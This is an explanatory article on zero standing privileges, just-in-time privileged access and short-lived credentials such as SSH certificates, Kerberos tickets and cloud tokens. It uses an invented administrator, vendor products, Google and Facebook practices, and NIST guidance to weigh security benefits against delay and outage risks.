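# Zero standing privileges and short-lived credentials: temporary access as a defense against intruders

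## What are standing privileges, and what would replace them?

A standing privilege is an access right that stays active whether or not its holder is using it. A company's database administrator, for example, usually keeps the right to read, change or delete every table even while she is asleep. Zero standing privileges (ZSP) is a target state in which identities hold privileged rights only while a task requires them. Organizations move towards it with just-in-time grants, which give a right on request, for a stated purpose and a limited time, and then remove it automatically. They also use short-lived credentials, which are certificates, tokens or keys that stop working minutes or hours after issue.

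Both practices are designed to limit an intruder who has already got in somewhere. They do little to keep him off the first machine, but they are meant to ensure that he finds no lasting access there. He may be after a payroll database, the controls of a power station or the weights of an AI model (the learned numbers that make up the model, which anyone who copies them can run).

### Credentials and rights

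A computer system settles two matters before it lets anyone do anything. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request. Authorization determines what that person or program may do. A credential belongs to authentication: it is the password, key, certificate or token that backs up a claim to be somebody. A right belongs to authorization, and is normally an entry in the system's own records that permits a given identity to take a given action. A passport and a visa stand in roughly this relation. Either can expire while the other remains good, and a traveller needs both. (Some tokens carry a list of rights inside them, which blurs the line without removing it.)

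The distinction between credentials and rights matters because a thief who steals a password can do whatever its account is allowed to do when he uses it. A defender can therefore make the password expire quickly or limit the account's rights.

### One administrator's week

Marta is an invented but typical database administrator at a mid-sized company. On Monday she spends 45 minutes installing a patch on a database server. On Wednesday she spends 15 minutes restoring a deleted table. On Thursday evening she spends two hours moving the customer records to a new machine. The rest of her work that week is email, meetings and checking charts of disk usage, none of which requires special privileges. She has those privileges all week but uses them for only three of its 168 hours. During the other 165 hours, about 98% of the week, they are useful only to someone who steals her credentials.

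For those three hours, Marta relies on an account, a right and a credential. The account is a second login that she keeps apart from her email and uses only for administration. The right is the account's membership of a group with full control of every database. The credential is a key file on her laptop that opens the account. The company can make any one of these temporary without changing the other two, and the results differ a good deal depending on which it chooses.

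If it shortens only the life of the credential, Marta's key expires eight hours after issue, and each morning her laptop fetches a new one from the issuer, the system that checks requests and creates short-lived credentials. A key that an intruder copies on Monday is useless by Tuesday. But the account and its right remain, so if he also controls the laptop, he may be able to obtain Tuesday's key much as Marta does.

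Suppose instead that the company removes only the right. Marta's password lasts all year and her account still exists, but the account belongs to no privileged group until she asks. She is now an eligible user, a person who may request a right but does not currently hold it. An intruder who logs in with her password on Saturday gets an account that can do almost nothing. He can request the right under her name, with success depending on who or what approves such requests, or he can wait until Thursday evening for Marta to obtain the right herself.

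The company could also remove the permanent account. Its systems would create a login for Thursday's migration and delete it when the work is done, so there would be no account to log in to on Friday. But the system that creates logins would remain, and anyone who gained control of it could create their own.

Removing 98% of the hours of privileged access does not remove 98% of the risk. An intruder who stole one password and left loses nearly all opportunity to use it, but one who stays on Marta's laptop loses much less because they can wait for her to be granted access.

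### Why intruders want access that lasts

The adversaries that security agencies worry about most are patient. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with the expertise and resources to create its own opportunities by cyber, physical and deceptive means. It tries to establish and extend footholds inside an organization so that it can take information out, damage the organization's work, or be in position to do either later. It pursues its aims repeatedly over a long period and adapts to what the defenders do. According to *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, such groups generally have ties to states such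 as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

An adversary of this kind often loses the original way in. The owner of a web server may patch the flaw, or someone may restart a machine and erase malicious code that existed only in its memory. A copied password still works afterward because neither a patch nor a restart changes it.

An intruder with a working credential is also hard to detect. The log shows a successful login by Marta, as it does on most days. Ross and Pillitteri include a requirement to monitor accounts for atypical usage, such as access at times of day or from locations that do not fit a person's normal pattern. That helps less with administrators than with other staff, because people who repair servers do work at odd hours. Where rights exist only under a grant, the defender can check whether there was a request and whether the work matched its stated purpose, which is a firmer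 test than comparing the access with a person's normal pattern.

Standing privileges also help intruders with lateral movement, which means moving from the first compromised machine or account to others. The first machine is rarely the one an intruder wants, and may belong to a salesperson who opened the wrong attachment. But administrators' accounts tend to work on many machines, so one such account can get the intruder most of the way to the target. Remediant (2019), a company that sold software for controlling privileged access, argued that standing access gives intruders the chance to move in this way "even with a password vaulting solution in place". A vault stores administrators' passwords, releases them when someone needs them and can change them afterwards. It protects the password but leaves the account's privileges in place, so an intruder who reaches the account by another route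 has all its rights. Remediant was selling a product against vaults, but its reasoning holds up, and the example of Marta's eight-hour key illustrates the same point.

Expiry can force an adversary to repeat some of its work, with some chance of detection each time, but it won't make a determined one give up. The word "persistent" in the definition describes the adversary and its campaign, and a group that comes back repeatedly over years will come back after a credential lapses.

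### From least privilege to zero standing privileges

The underlying principle is least privilege, which means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges needed to complete the job. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in a list of design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also limits the damage from a deliberate attack. Another principle on their list, separation of privilege, is that a lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one, because two different people can hold the keys.

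Read literally, least privilege already limits how long access lasts. Marta's job on Thursday ends after two hours, so any access she keeps after that is more than the job needs. In practice, organizations have mostly used the principle to limit what people can access, such as which databases Marta may use, and have reviewed those decisions once or twice a year, if at all. Zero standing privileges adds little to the 1975 principle beyond applying it to duration as well.

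The newer phrase spread through Gartner, a research and advisory firm whose reports influence much corporate software buying. In 2019 Gartner published *Remove Standing Privileges Through a Just-In-Time PAM Approach*. PAM stands for privileged access management, the industry's name for products that control administrators' accounts. According to a December 2019 press release from Remediant announcing the report, Gartner recommended that security leaders adopt a zero standing privileges strategy through a just-in-time model. The release's headline also claims that Remediant pioneered the approach, so it is unclear who first used the phrase.

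Along with the recommendation, Gartner forecast that 40% of privileged access activity would use zero standing privileges by 2022, according to a summary on Bitpipe (2020), an online library of trade papers. Because the percentage is based on activity, it leaves out unused accounts, which are what an intruder hopes to find. A company could run 40% of its administrators' sessions through temporary grants and still keep hundreds of permanent administrator accounts that nobody has used for months.

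Gartner published another report on the subject in April 2025, which Rosak, of the security vendor Xage, cites as *Reduce Risk Through a Just-in-Time Approach to PAM*. The title is more modest than the 2019 one, though a title alone is weak evidence. Rosak describes current practice as limiting both how long each grant lasts and what it covers.

*Zero Standing Privileges The Essentials*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, takes the "zero" literally: an identity that is not in use has no entitlements until a user needs them and a policy or an automated check authorizes them. A companion piece, *Zero Standing Privileges (ZSP) Vendor Myths vs Reality*, is more cautious. It says that some use of shared privileged accounts will always be necessary, to configure cloud and software development environments and to deal with emergencies. Its example is the recovery from the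 CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update to a security product crashed Windows computers around the world. An organization that could administer its machines only through a system running on those same machines would have been in serious trouble. Break-glass access, an emergency route that bypasses normal approval and raises an alarm when used, exists for such cases and is effectively a standing privilege.

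According to the same piece, few vendors can create a privilege for the occasion and remove it afterwards, and most "merely elevate access to pre-existing roles". In Marta's case, the usual product adds her to the full-access database group for two hours and then removes her. The stricter kind creates a right to the customer database alone and deletes it at the end of the evening. Marta would hardly notice the difference, but the usual product leaves the full-access group in place all week, so an intruder who has learned to edit group memberships could add an account to it.

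### Where the practices sit in NIST's guidance

Vendors coined most of this vocabulary, and NIST's differs. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), NIST SP 800-160 Volume 2, describes how to build systems that can anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks. In its framework, temporary access falls under two separate techniques. Non-persistence covers information, services and connections that exist only for as long as someone needs them. Privilege restriction includes dynamic privileges, which are rights that rise and fall with circumstances. A just-in-time grant is a dynamic privilege, while a key that expires after eight hours, or a login that exists for one evening, fits better under non-persistence. An organization could therefore do well on one technique and badly on the other, as Marta's company did when it shortened the life of her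 key but left her rights unchanged.

Advice like this becomes binding mainly through contracts. SP 800-172, the source of the definition of the advanced persistent threat, lists measures for companies and other outside organizations that hold sensitive but unclassified federal information connected with a critical program or a high value asset. NIST released the current edition, Revision 3 (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), on 13 May 2026 to replace the edition of February 2021, and said it had expanded the requirements in areas including access control. The Wiley alert reports 80 new requirements, 12 withdrawn and 12 substantially changed.

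The final public draft of that revision, from September 2025, has just over a hundred active requirements and marks 12 as withdrawn, the same number that Wiley gives for the final edition. Several of the requirements relate to temporary access.

| Requirement in the draft | Bearing on temporary access |
|---|---|
| Dual authorization for privileged commands (03.01.01E) | Two authorized people must approve. Sets no time limit on anyone's rights. |
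| Dual authorization for audit information, system changes, media sanitization and backup deletion (four requirements) | Applies the same rule to particular actions. |
| Attribute-based access control (03.01.09E) | Rules may take account of time of day or location, and can grant access dynamically. Does not oblige anyone to write a rule that expires. |
| Expiration of cached authenticators (03.05.05E) | Concerns the life of a credential, but only of saved copies. |
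| Non-persistent information; non-persistent system components and services (03.14.05E, 03.14.15E) | Non-persistence applied to data and machines rather than to people's rights. |

Dual authorization, also called two-party authorization, requires a second person to approve an access or action before it happens. It is Saltzer and Schroeder's lock with two keys. Ross and Pillitteri write that it reduces the risk from insiders, "including adversaries who have obtained credentials". An intruder with Marta's key and rights still needs one of her colleagues to agree. Ross and Pillitteri advise rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk that two people collude, and weighing the danger of delay where public safety may depend on an immediate response. NIST lets each organization or federal agency decide which commands the rule covers.

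None of the draft's requirements is titled just-in-time access or time-limited administrator rights. A contractor could require a second approver for every dangerous command, expire its cached passwords and rebuild its servers from clean copies every week, and its administrators could still hold their rights at all times.

Pillitteri and Ross state that they do not expect a federal agency to impose every requirement on the list, and that the choice depends on the agency's mission and its assessment of risk. The best-known scheme to draw on the publication is the US defense department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. According to the Wiley alert, contractors at the scheme's third level must still meet 24 requirements from the 2021 edition, and the department will need further rulemaking before the new requirements apply.

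## How does a just-in-time grant work, and what does it cost its users?

NIST's requirements let organizations decide how their administrators get their rights, so the details of a just-in-time grant depend mostly on the product a company buys or builds. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM) is a useful example because its documentation describes every step and the product's gaps. PIM controls who holds administrative roles, which are named sets of rights, in Microsoft's cloud services.

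### One grant, from request to removal

Suppose Marta also covers for the colleague who runs the company's email, and needs the email administrator's role two or three times a month. Microsoft calls a standing assignment "active", and one that she must activate before use "eligible". Her company makes her eligible with no end date, which PIM allows. Marta can then ask for power over people's mailboxes at any time, but she has none until she activates the role.

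When someone reports a mail fault, Marta opens her list of roles, selects the email role and types a reason. She can also ask for a later start, or limit the role to the resources she needs, as Microsoft recommends. Her company caps how long each activation lasts, and can set that cap anywhere from one to 24 hours. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests 30 to 60 minutes for routine changes and a few hours for maintenance, so a company that leaves the cap at 24 hours loses much of the benefit of temporary access.

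The typed reason doesn't prove much. A company can also require a support ticket number, but according to Microsoft, PIM does not check it against any ticketing system. Google uses a stricter version, which Barrett, Joyner and colleagues call "structured justification" in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a book by Google engineers. The reason has to be a reference that software can check. If a support agent opens a customer's payment details under a case number, for example, the software can confirm that that customer opened the case. An intruder would need a genuine case about the right customer, whereas PIM would accept any plausible sentence.

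PIM can then require Marta to use multifactor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity such as a prompt on her phone. But if she has already given that proof during her session, she may not have to give it again, so the check may not stop an intruder who already controls the session. The company can fix this by requiring fresh authentication for every activation, although one check then covers any other role she activates in the next ten minutes. The company can also require her to activate the role from a device it manages. Once active, however, the role works on any device where she signs in, unless the company writes a second policy for people whose role is already active.

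Approval is optional. If the company doesn't require it, PIM activates the role as soon as Marta passes the automatic checks. Otherwise, PIM emails the approvers the company has named, and the first to respond decides the request. Microsoft does not let people approve their own requests or let programs approve requests at all. If nobody responds within 24 hours, Marta has to ask again, and the company cannot change that time limit.

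Once an approver agrees, PIM adds Marta to the role within seconds and notifies the senior administrators, who can revoke it. It also records who asked, for which role, why and for how long. This record shows that Marta could change the email system on Tuesday afternoon, but someone has to read the email system's own logs to find out what she changed. According to Gartner (2016), fewer than 5% of organizations tracked and reviewed privileged activity in 2015, and the rest at best recorded who used privileged access, when and where.

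When the time runs out, PIM removes the role, again within seconds. Marta can give it up sooner, though not in the first five minutes. An application that has stored a record of her role may keep letting her in for a while after PIM removes the role.

### Membership, account or proxy

PIM grants temporary membership in a role. The role exists all week, but Marta belongs to it for an hour. Microsoft's *Activate your group membership or ownership in Privileged Identity Management* describes the same procedure for groups, which Marta would need for her Thursday migration of the customer records. The design is popular because the databases already check group membership and need no changes. But during the two hours of the migration, Marta has all of the group's access, and so does an intruder on her laptop.

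A company can instead create the right, or the whole account, for a specific task. Gartner lists this as a separate product feature from merely shortening a user's time with privileged access, and in a comparison of vendors it uses the term zero standing privileges for this stricter design. Marta's temporary login on Thursday would cover the customer records and the new machine but no other database. Somebody has to work out beforehand what the migration requires, and an omission stops the work halfway. The tables she creates that evening also need an owner after her login disappears, and the logs have to connect the login with her. An intruder on her laptop can still use the login while it lasts, but it gives him much less access than the full-access group would.

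With a proxy, the person never holds the right. She sends a request to an intermediate system, which performs the action for her if the rules permit it. Google uses "safe proxies" in Zero Touch Prod, a project covering its production systems, the live systems that serve its users. The project requires every change to production to be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made through an audited break-glass route.

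Google's Tool Proxy handles the commands that engineers would otherwise run directly on servers. To stop a running job, for example, an engineer types the usual command at her workstation with the proxy's address in front of it. The proxy logs the request and checks that she belongs to the administrators' group. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy holds it until a lead administrator approves it, then runs it and returns the output. The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies, so she cannot bypass the proxy.

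The second person therefore approves one command that she can read, whereas PIM's approver grants a role for several hours. Barrett and colleagues write that, for narrow actions in general, the approver can be much more confident about what she is authorizing. An intruder on the engineer's workstation can still submit commands, but the proxy logs each one and can require a colleague's approval. The gain depends on how people write the rules. Google's published example lets administrators run its job-control tool with any parameters if a lead approves, so the protection depends on the lead reading the command.

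Google acknowledges that proxies have drawbacks, including running costs, policy errors and engineers who would rather connect directly. A proxy is also a central machine that an adversary could take over. Google responds that the proxy passes on the requester's identity and executes nothing under a role of its own. This is only partly reassuring for the Tool Proxy, because servers normally accept administrative commands only from it.

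### Google's estimate of preventable outages

Google built Zero Touch Prod largely to prevent accidents. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, a conference talk by two of its engineers, begin with somebody who means to shut down an idle cluster of machines and mistypes its name. They also mention malicious engineers and stolen credentials, but their arithmetic is about mistakes. A service needs about 14 engineers to keep someone on call at all hours, and 100 services need 1,400. Suppose that each of them has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage is

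1 − 0.999^14 ≈ 1.4% for one team, and 1 − 0.999^1,400 ≈ 75% for all of them.

The 0.1% is an assumed probability over no stated period, and the formula treats the mistakes as independent. But the risk grows with the number of people in the same way whatever the exact figure. The same formula works for stolen credentials if 0.1% is taken as the chance that a given engineer's credentials are stolen.

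Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, the company set criteria for which outages were in scope, applied them to a statistically relevant set of post-mortems (the reviews that engineers write after an outage), and extrapolated to the rest. In Google's book, the figure is 13% of all the outages evaluated, but in the talk it is 13% of all outages "in scope". If the criteria excluded outages that no access control could have affected, the share of all outages would be lower than 13%. Neither account gives the criteria or the number of post-mortems.

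The 13% figure also depends on hypothetical judgments about whether a control would have prevented an outage, and it combines preventable outages with ones that would only have been milder. Zero Touch Prod also includes automatic safety checks and limits on how fast a change can spread, so some unknown part of the 13% has nothing to do with access rights. Still, Czapiński and Wolafka say that the savings from avoided outages were significantly higher than the cost of adoption. If so, an organization could justify restricting its engineers' access on grounds of reliability alone.

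### Delay, careless approval and rights that stay broad

Users first notice the wait. Marta's restoration of a deleted table on Wednesday takes 15 minutes. If her approver is at lunch for 40 minutes, the job takes nearly four times as long, and the table is missing throughout. People respond by finding ways around the control. In CyberArk's survey, *New Study*, 66% of respondents said that traditional reviews of privileged access delay projects, and 63% admitted that employees bypass controls to move faster. CyberArk sells privileged access products, so it has an interest in making older methods look bad, and a review is not quite the same as an approval. Still, the 63% figure is a reason to be careful about adding a slow step, since a control that people avoid delays work and gives little protection.

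Most of the delay is avoidable, because most requests don't need a person to approve them. Barrett and colleagues recommend sorting data and actions by the harm they could cause, and reserving the strictest controls for the most harmful. In their example, anyone in the company can read public data, but nobody has permanent read access to highly sensitive data. Marta's company could automatically approve requests to restore a single table and require a colleague's approval only for the migration. She could also ask on Thursday morning for rights that begin that evening.

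Scheduled grants help with urgent work. An organization can tie access rights to the on-call rota, so that an engineer receives them when her shift starts and loses them when it ends. Czapiński and Wolafka assume that two of a team's 14 engineers are on call at a time. In that case, using the rota would cut the number of people with access at any moment by 86%, and nobody would have to wake an approver at night. However, the two on call have standing access for their whole shift, even if nothing breaks.

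Careless approval is harder to deal with than delay, and some remedies for delay make approval more careless. An approver who sees 30 requests a week, all of them legitimate, will probably stop reading them. Naming more approvers shortens the wait, but where the first response decides, as in PIM, it also makes it more likely that someone in a hurry will decide on a bad request. Microsoft recommends naming at least two approvers in case one is away, but a single response still decides each request.

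An approver may also read the request, dislike it and agree anyway. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer might not feel able to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing at her desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to the security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit all approvals of a certain type, or a percentage of them. They write that the system is "of little value" if the people and the technology don't allow someone to say no. They give no figures for how often approvers catch a bad request, so the protection a second person adds is hard to quantify.

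Even a careful approver may be working on a compromised machine. In a large organization, the requester and the approver usually have the same kind of centrally managed workstation, so an intruder who can take over one can perhaps take over both. Google therefore sends the riskiest requests back to the requester's phone, which it has locked down more tightly than a workstation, and requires her to confirm there. This protects against widespread compromise of workstations but not against a dishonest engineer, who would confirm the request, so Barrett and colleagues advise combining it with a second person's approval.

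A grant can pass all of these checks and still give far too much access. PIM has one group of settings for each role, which applies to everyone assigned to that role. A company with a single powerful database role must therefore choose between strict rules that delay small jobs and lax rules that also cover dangerous ones. Narrower roles solve this problem, and *The Case for Zero Standing Privileges*, from the identity software vendor Okta, urges customers to define their own for that reason.

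Barrett and colleagues propose limiting the actions that a grant allows. For example, an automated program might update the configuration file on a set of web servers. If it logs in to the servers in the usual way, it can also stop them permanently or read any data they can read. A small purpose-built command that accepts a configuration file and restarts the server would not let the program do either. This adds work for the people who have to build and maintain the commands. A company with thousands of fine-grained rules also needs tools to work out who can reach a given piece of data, because such rules can make this difficult to determine.

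Some access is not granted just in time. PIM lets a company give people permanent active assignments, and it cannot require multifactor authentication when they use them, because these assignments have no activation step. Companies usually make such exceptions for a sensible reason, such as an old application that cannot handle changing rights, and then never revisit them. The UK Cabinet Office tells its staff to hold a documented periodic review wherever users with business-critical privileges don't have just-in-time access, but its guidance leaves the interval "to be defined". An expiry date on the exception, which PIM can set, would be a stronger safeguard because access would end unless someone extended it.

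Czapiński and Wolafka recommend measuring the problem with figures such as how many people belong to production groups and how often engineers use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. These figures are useful because a company learns little about its remaining exceptions from buying a product. *Zero Standing Privileges*, an article from the vendor SSH.COM, reports Gartner's finding that many organizations do not plan for changes to their working procedures and so have security gaps even after they deploy a tool.

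### When the issuer is down

A company that removes every standing right depends entirely on the system that grants rights, so its designers must decide what happens when that system fails. *Reliability, Security, and AI risk*, a set of notes on the Google book, illustrates the choice with an electronic door lock. If the lock opens when the power fails, people can get out, but an adversary can get in by cutting the power. If it stays locked, cutting the power doesn't let the adversary in, but people can be trapped inside. A system that grants access to sensitive data generally has to deny access when it fails, so its owners need another way to get in.

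A company can lock itself out of its own cloud account even without an outage. Microsoft warns that this will happen if all the company's senior administrators are eligible but none is active, activation requires approval, and nobody has named any approvers. PIM then falls back on the active senior administrators as approvers, so nobody can approve a request. A company could cause this by removing standing privileges from every senior administrator and forgetting to name approvers.

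Google has a separate fallback for each component. If the approval service fails, Czapiński and Wolafka advise calling the team that runs it, or acting alone with a written justification that should alert the security staff. If the proxy can't reach a system it relies on, the team responsible can switch it to an emergency mode in which, for instance, it stores its logs locally. If the proxy itself is down, engineers ask for temporary membership of the production groups, which is the kind of grant that PIM makes routinely.

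Break-glass access is the last resort when every other method fails, and its rules are the opposite of those a company applies to its other administrators. Microsoft advises every organization to keep at least two emergency accounts with permanently active Global Administrator rights, which give wide power over the whole system. The rights are permanent because an account that someone had to activate would be useless if activation failed. For similar reasons, the accounts should not depend on any other login system or on an employee's phone, their credentials should never expire, and the company should exempt them from policies that could block a sign-in.

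Emergency accounts rely on physical storage and alarms because they lack other controls. Microsoft recommends securing them with a hardware security key or certificate, of a different type from the one administrators normally use, and storing these credentials in fireproof safes at separate locations. Any sign-in triggers its sample alarm, which notifies other administrators by email and text message. Whoever uses an account should work from a designated secure workstation. Afterwards, a review team establishes whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and examines what the person did. Because the accounts don't belong to individuals, their logs don't identify who used them. Microsoft offers separate emergency accounts for individual administrators as an alternative where accountability matters more.

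Barrett and colleagues advise that, in general, only an organization's site reliability engineers, the staff responsible for keeping services running, should be able to use break-glass access. They recommend that one kind of emergency access work only from "panic rooms", places with extra physical security. Teams may review the past week's uses at a regular meeting, where a colleague is well placed to notice someone who keeps opening a resource they don't need. Repeated use for the same job also suggests that engineers lack a proper tool for it. Barrett and colleagues warn that without such reviews, break-glass access can become routine.

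Emergency routes also become unreliable when nobody uses them. Microsoft recommends testing them at least every 90 days and after relevant staff changes, including checking that the alarm goes off. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), the book that contains the Google chapters, opens with a case from September 2012. Google told thousands of employees that it had changed the WiFi password on its commuter buses, and they all went to look it up in an internal password manager built for a small group of administrators. The main copy failed under the load, and then the backup failed too. The service had not had an outage in its five years, so the engineer on call had no experience of repairing it, and the recovery eventually required a power drill.

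Facebook had a much larger failure on 4 October 2021. According to Facebook (2021), engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the capacity of the network that connects its data centers. The command disconnected all of them, because a bug in an auditing tool kept the tool from stopping it. Facebook's servers for DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses, then withdrew themselves from the internet, as they were designed to do when they could not reach a data center. The loss of DNS left outsiders unable to find Facebook's sites and broke many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate.

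Facebook's separate emergency network was also down, so the company sent engineers to the data centers. The buildings are hard to enter, and the equipment inside is hard to modify even with physical access, so activating the secure access procedures took extra time. The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. US Eastern Time and lasted until the evening, according to Communications of the ACM.

The Facebook case is relevant because the normal route and the emergency route failed together, although Facebook's account does not mention just-in-time grants or suggest that an expired right or an absent approver caused the delay. An organization that relies on an issuer can make the same mistake, for example by keeping the instructions for its emergency accounts on a server that people can reach only through the issuer. To guard against this kind of failure, Microsoft advises that any device needed for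 emergency sign-in have two network paths that cannot fail for the same reason.

Facebook argued that much greater day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. It did not say how many of the lost hours were due to the security measures, so outsiders cannot check whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. The company had regularly practised taking whole data centers and regions offline, and it credits those drills with a smooth restart once the network was back. But it had never rehearsed losing the entire network, when its engineers would need another way in.

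### How many organizations do this

Despite these costs, Gartner expected just-in-time access to grow from 10% to 40% of privileged access activity in about three years, by 2022, according to *Gartner: standing privileges in IT are a risk* (Virkkula, 2019), a post for SSH.COM. SSH.COM was selling a product for this purpose, so it had reason to publicize a forecast of rapid growth.

In a more recent survey for CyberArk, by contrast, only 1% of respondents said that their organization had fully implemented a modern just-in-time model, and 91% said that at least half of its privileged access was always on. The polling company Censuswide questioned 500 US workers in November 2025, including database administrators, site reliability engineers and software engineers.

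These figures do not strictly contradict the forecast, because the forecast counted activity, which excludes unused accounts, while CyberArk asked about access. "Fully implemented" is also a strict standard that a company with a single old exception might not meet. CyberArk benefits from a low number, as SSH.COM did from a high forecast.

CyberArk's published results also do not separate human administrators from programs and automated jobs, whose access is often permanent because they run all the time, so the 91% may make people's access look worse than it is. Even so, if at least half of the privileged access at nine in ten organizations is always on, most of them probably have not converted their human administrators completely. Gartner seems to have become no more optimistic. Xage Security's *Gartner Report*, a vendor's page promoting later Gartner research, quotes the judgment that the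 risk from standing privileges "remains high, even with PAM tools in place".

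## How do short-lived certificates and tokens work?

With a just-in-time grant, Marta loses her rights once the job is over. The credential she logs in with can expire separately, and most systems that issue such credentials depend on digital signatures. A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The owner signs a particular piece of data with the private key, which is kept secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone changes the data afterwards or signs it with a different private key.

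### An SSH certificate that lasts eight hours

Administrators usually log in to remote servers through Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol for encrypted logins over untrusted networks. Marta's eight-hour key from the first section is, more exactly, a key with an SSH certificate that is valid for eight hours. *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), a draft standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force, specifies what such a certificate contains and how a server must check it.

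At 9:00 Marta signs in to her company's login system with her password and a prompt on her phone. Her laptop generates a fresh key pair, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the certificate authority (CA), which issues SSH certificates. The CA confirms the sign-in, looks up what Marta may access and fills in a certificate with her public key, a serial number, an identifier for the logs ("marta"), a start time of 9:00 and an end time of 17:00. The certificate also lists one or more "principals", which are names that servers match against their own rules. Marta's only principal is "database-admins". The CA signs the certificate and sends it back. Nothing in it is secret, because it is useless without the private key on the laptop.

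At 10:00 she asks a database server to log her in to its administrator account. Her laptop sends the certificate, along with a signature that it makes with her private key over data unique to this connection. The server has never seen Marta's key before. It holds only the CA's public key and a short list of the principals that may use each account, and it checks that:

1. the CA's signature matches the certificate, so nobody has altered the names or dates;
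2. the laptop's signature matches the public key in the certificate, so whoever is connecting has the private key;
3. the certificate is for a user (servers can have certificates too, which let a laptop confirm that it has reached the right machine);
4. at least one principal in the certificate is on the list for the account she wants;
5. the current time falls between 9:00 and 17:00.

If every check passes, the server opens a session. At 17:01 the same certificate fails the last check on every server in the company, without anyone having to delete anything.

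The CA can add restrictions, such as the network addresses Marta may connect from or a single command she may run. It can also add permissions, such as relaying other traffic through the server. Under Miller's rules, a server must refuse a certificate that contains a restriction it doesn't recognize, but it ignores unrecognized permissions. An outdated server will therefore tend to give too little access rather than too much. However, the format doesn't require certificates to be short-lived. It reserves a special end date that means "never", so a careless CA can issue permanent certificates.

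### The permanent key on every server

In the older arrangement, Marta makes one key pair when she joins the company, and somebody copies her public key into a file on each server she needs. The server then accepts anyone who can sign with the matching private key, and the entry has no expiry date. If the company has 200 servers and 30 administrators who each need all of them, it has 6,000 entries. When Marta leaves, somebody must delete 200 of them, including any on servers that are off that day.

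Facebook's *Scalable and secure access with SSH* gives this as one reason for switching to certificates, and adds that unknown keys commonly turn up in such files. In his talk *How Netflix Gives All Its Engineers SSH Access*, Lewis (2016), a member of Netflix's security team, quotes NIST's observation that many organizations "don't even know how many SSH keys they have configured". His example is ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange that suffered three thefts in a month. The company had changed all its keys and rebuilt its systems with a new cloud provider, but one stolen SSH key made the later thefts possible through a backdoor. An expiring certificate would not have removed the backdoor. Lewis also considers whether Netflix's methods would have helped, and his answer includes requiring a second proof of identity at login, storing logs out of intruders' reach, and changing keys throughout.

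Facebook was among the first large companies to describe a certificate system of this kind (the sample certificate in its post dates from January 2016). It keeps engineers' private keys off their laptops because employees run too many things on them. Engineers instead log in to an intermediate machine called a bastion. They can reach it only from trusted networks and must give two proofs of identity. A background process there obtains a certificate listing every principal the engineer may use. Each principal stands for a zone, such as the web servers or the databases, and a server in the database zone rejects a certificate that covers only the web servers. Engineers often log in to a shared account with full privileges, but the server records which certificate opened the session, so the logs still identify the person.

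Reliability was as much a motive as security. If every server had to check each login against a central directory, an outage of that directory would lock engineers out just when they needed to repair it. A server that trusts a CA can check a certificate by itself. The bastions did rely on a central directory, though, so an engineer who had no certificate when the directory failed would presumably have been locked out. Facebook's sample certificate lasts a week, but the company advises those with an automated CA to consider a lifetime of about 24 hours.

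Netflix chose much shorter certificate lifetimes. Its CA, *BLESS*, is a small program that the company advises running in an isolated cloud account because it needs the signing key that every server trusts. The sample certificate in Lewis's talk is valid from 14:30 to 14:34 and lets its holder log in to one account from one address to run one command. Four minutes is enough because the server checks the dates only when a connection opens. As Lewis notes, sessions stay open after the certificate expires, so an engineer who connects at 14:33 can still be working at 18:00 unless something else ends the session.

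Netflix's very short-lived credentials came with very broad rights. All its engineers could get SSH access to live systems without waiting for approval, and the security team relied on logs and automatic alerts afterwards. An intruder who could pass the login checks as a Netflix engineer would not have needed approval either.

SSH certificates are no longer unusual. They originated in OpenSSH, which has supported them since 2010, and Miller lists eight other implementations, including PuTTY, a popular Windows program that added them in 2022. A company that still copies permanent keys to its servers probably has software that could use certificates instead.

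### Tickets, cloud credentials and web tokens

Kerberos, which MIT developed in the 1980s and which Windows company networks use for logins, applies the same idea with shared secrets instead of signatures. Marta signs in once to a central server and receives a ticket. Her computer uses it to request another ticket for each service she needs, without asking for her password again. The central server encrypts each of these tickets with a secret it shares only with that service. The service can decrypt the ticket, read Marta's name and the expiry time, and let her in without contacting the central server. Her computer must also encrypt the current time with a temporary key that came with the ticket, so a thief would need both the ticket and the key. The service checks this time against its own clock, and the login fails if the two machines' clocks differ by more than a few minutes. A ticket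 usually lasts about a working day.

Cloud providers issue temporary credentials to both people and programs. To use the Security Token Service (STS) of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a caller proves its identity and names a role. STS then returns a temporary key and session token that carry the role's rights. *Intent-Aware Authorization for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025), a preprint on the automated pipelines that build and release software, gives the example of a release job that receives AWS credentials for 15 minutes. The common alternative is a permanent AWS key in the job's settings, which works until someone deletes it.

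Web applications mostly use tokens. A signed web token is a short text containing the user's identity, the service it is for and its expiry time, with the issuer's signature attached. Any service with the issuer's public key can check it. *NEBULA* (2026), a specification for refresh tokens, contrasts this with an older design in which the token is a random string that the server looks up in its own records. Unlike Marta's SSH certificate, a signed web token is normally a bearer token, meaning it works for whoever presents it. Avirneni recommends that tokens of this type last 5 to 15 minutes in release pipelines.

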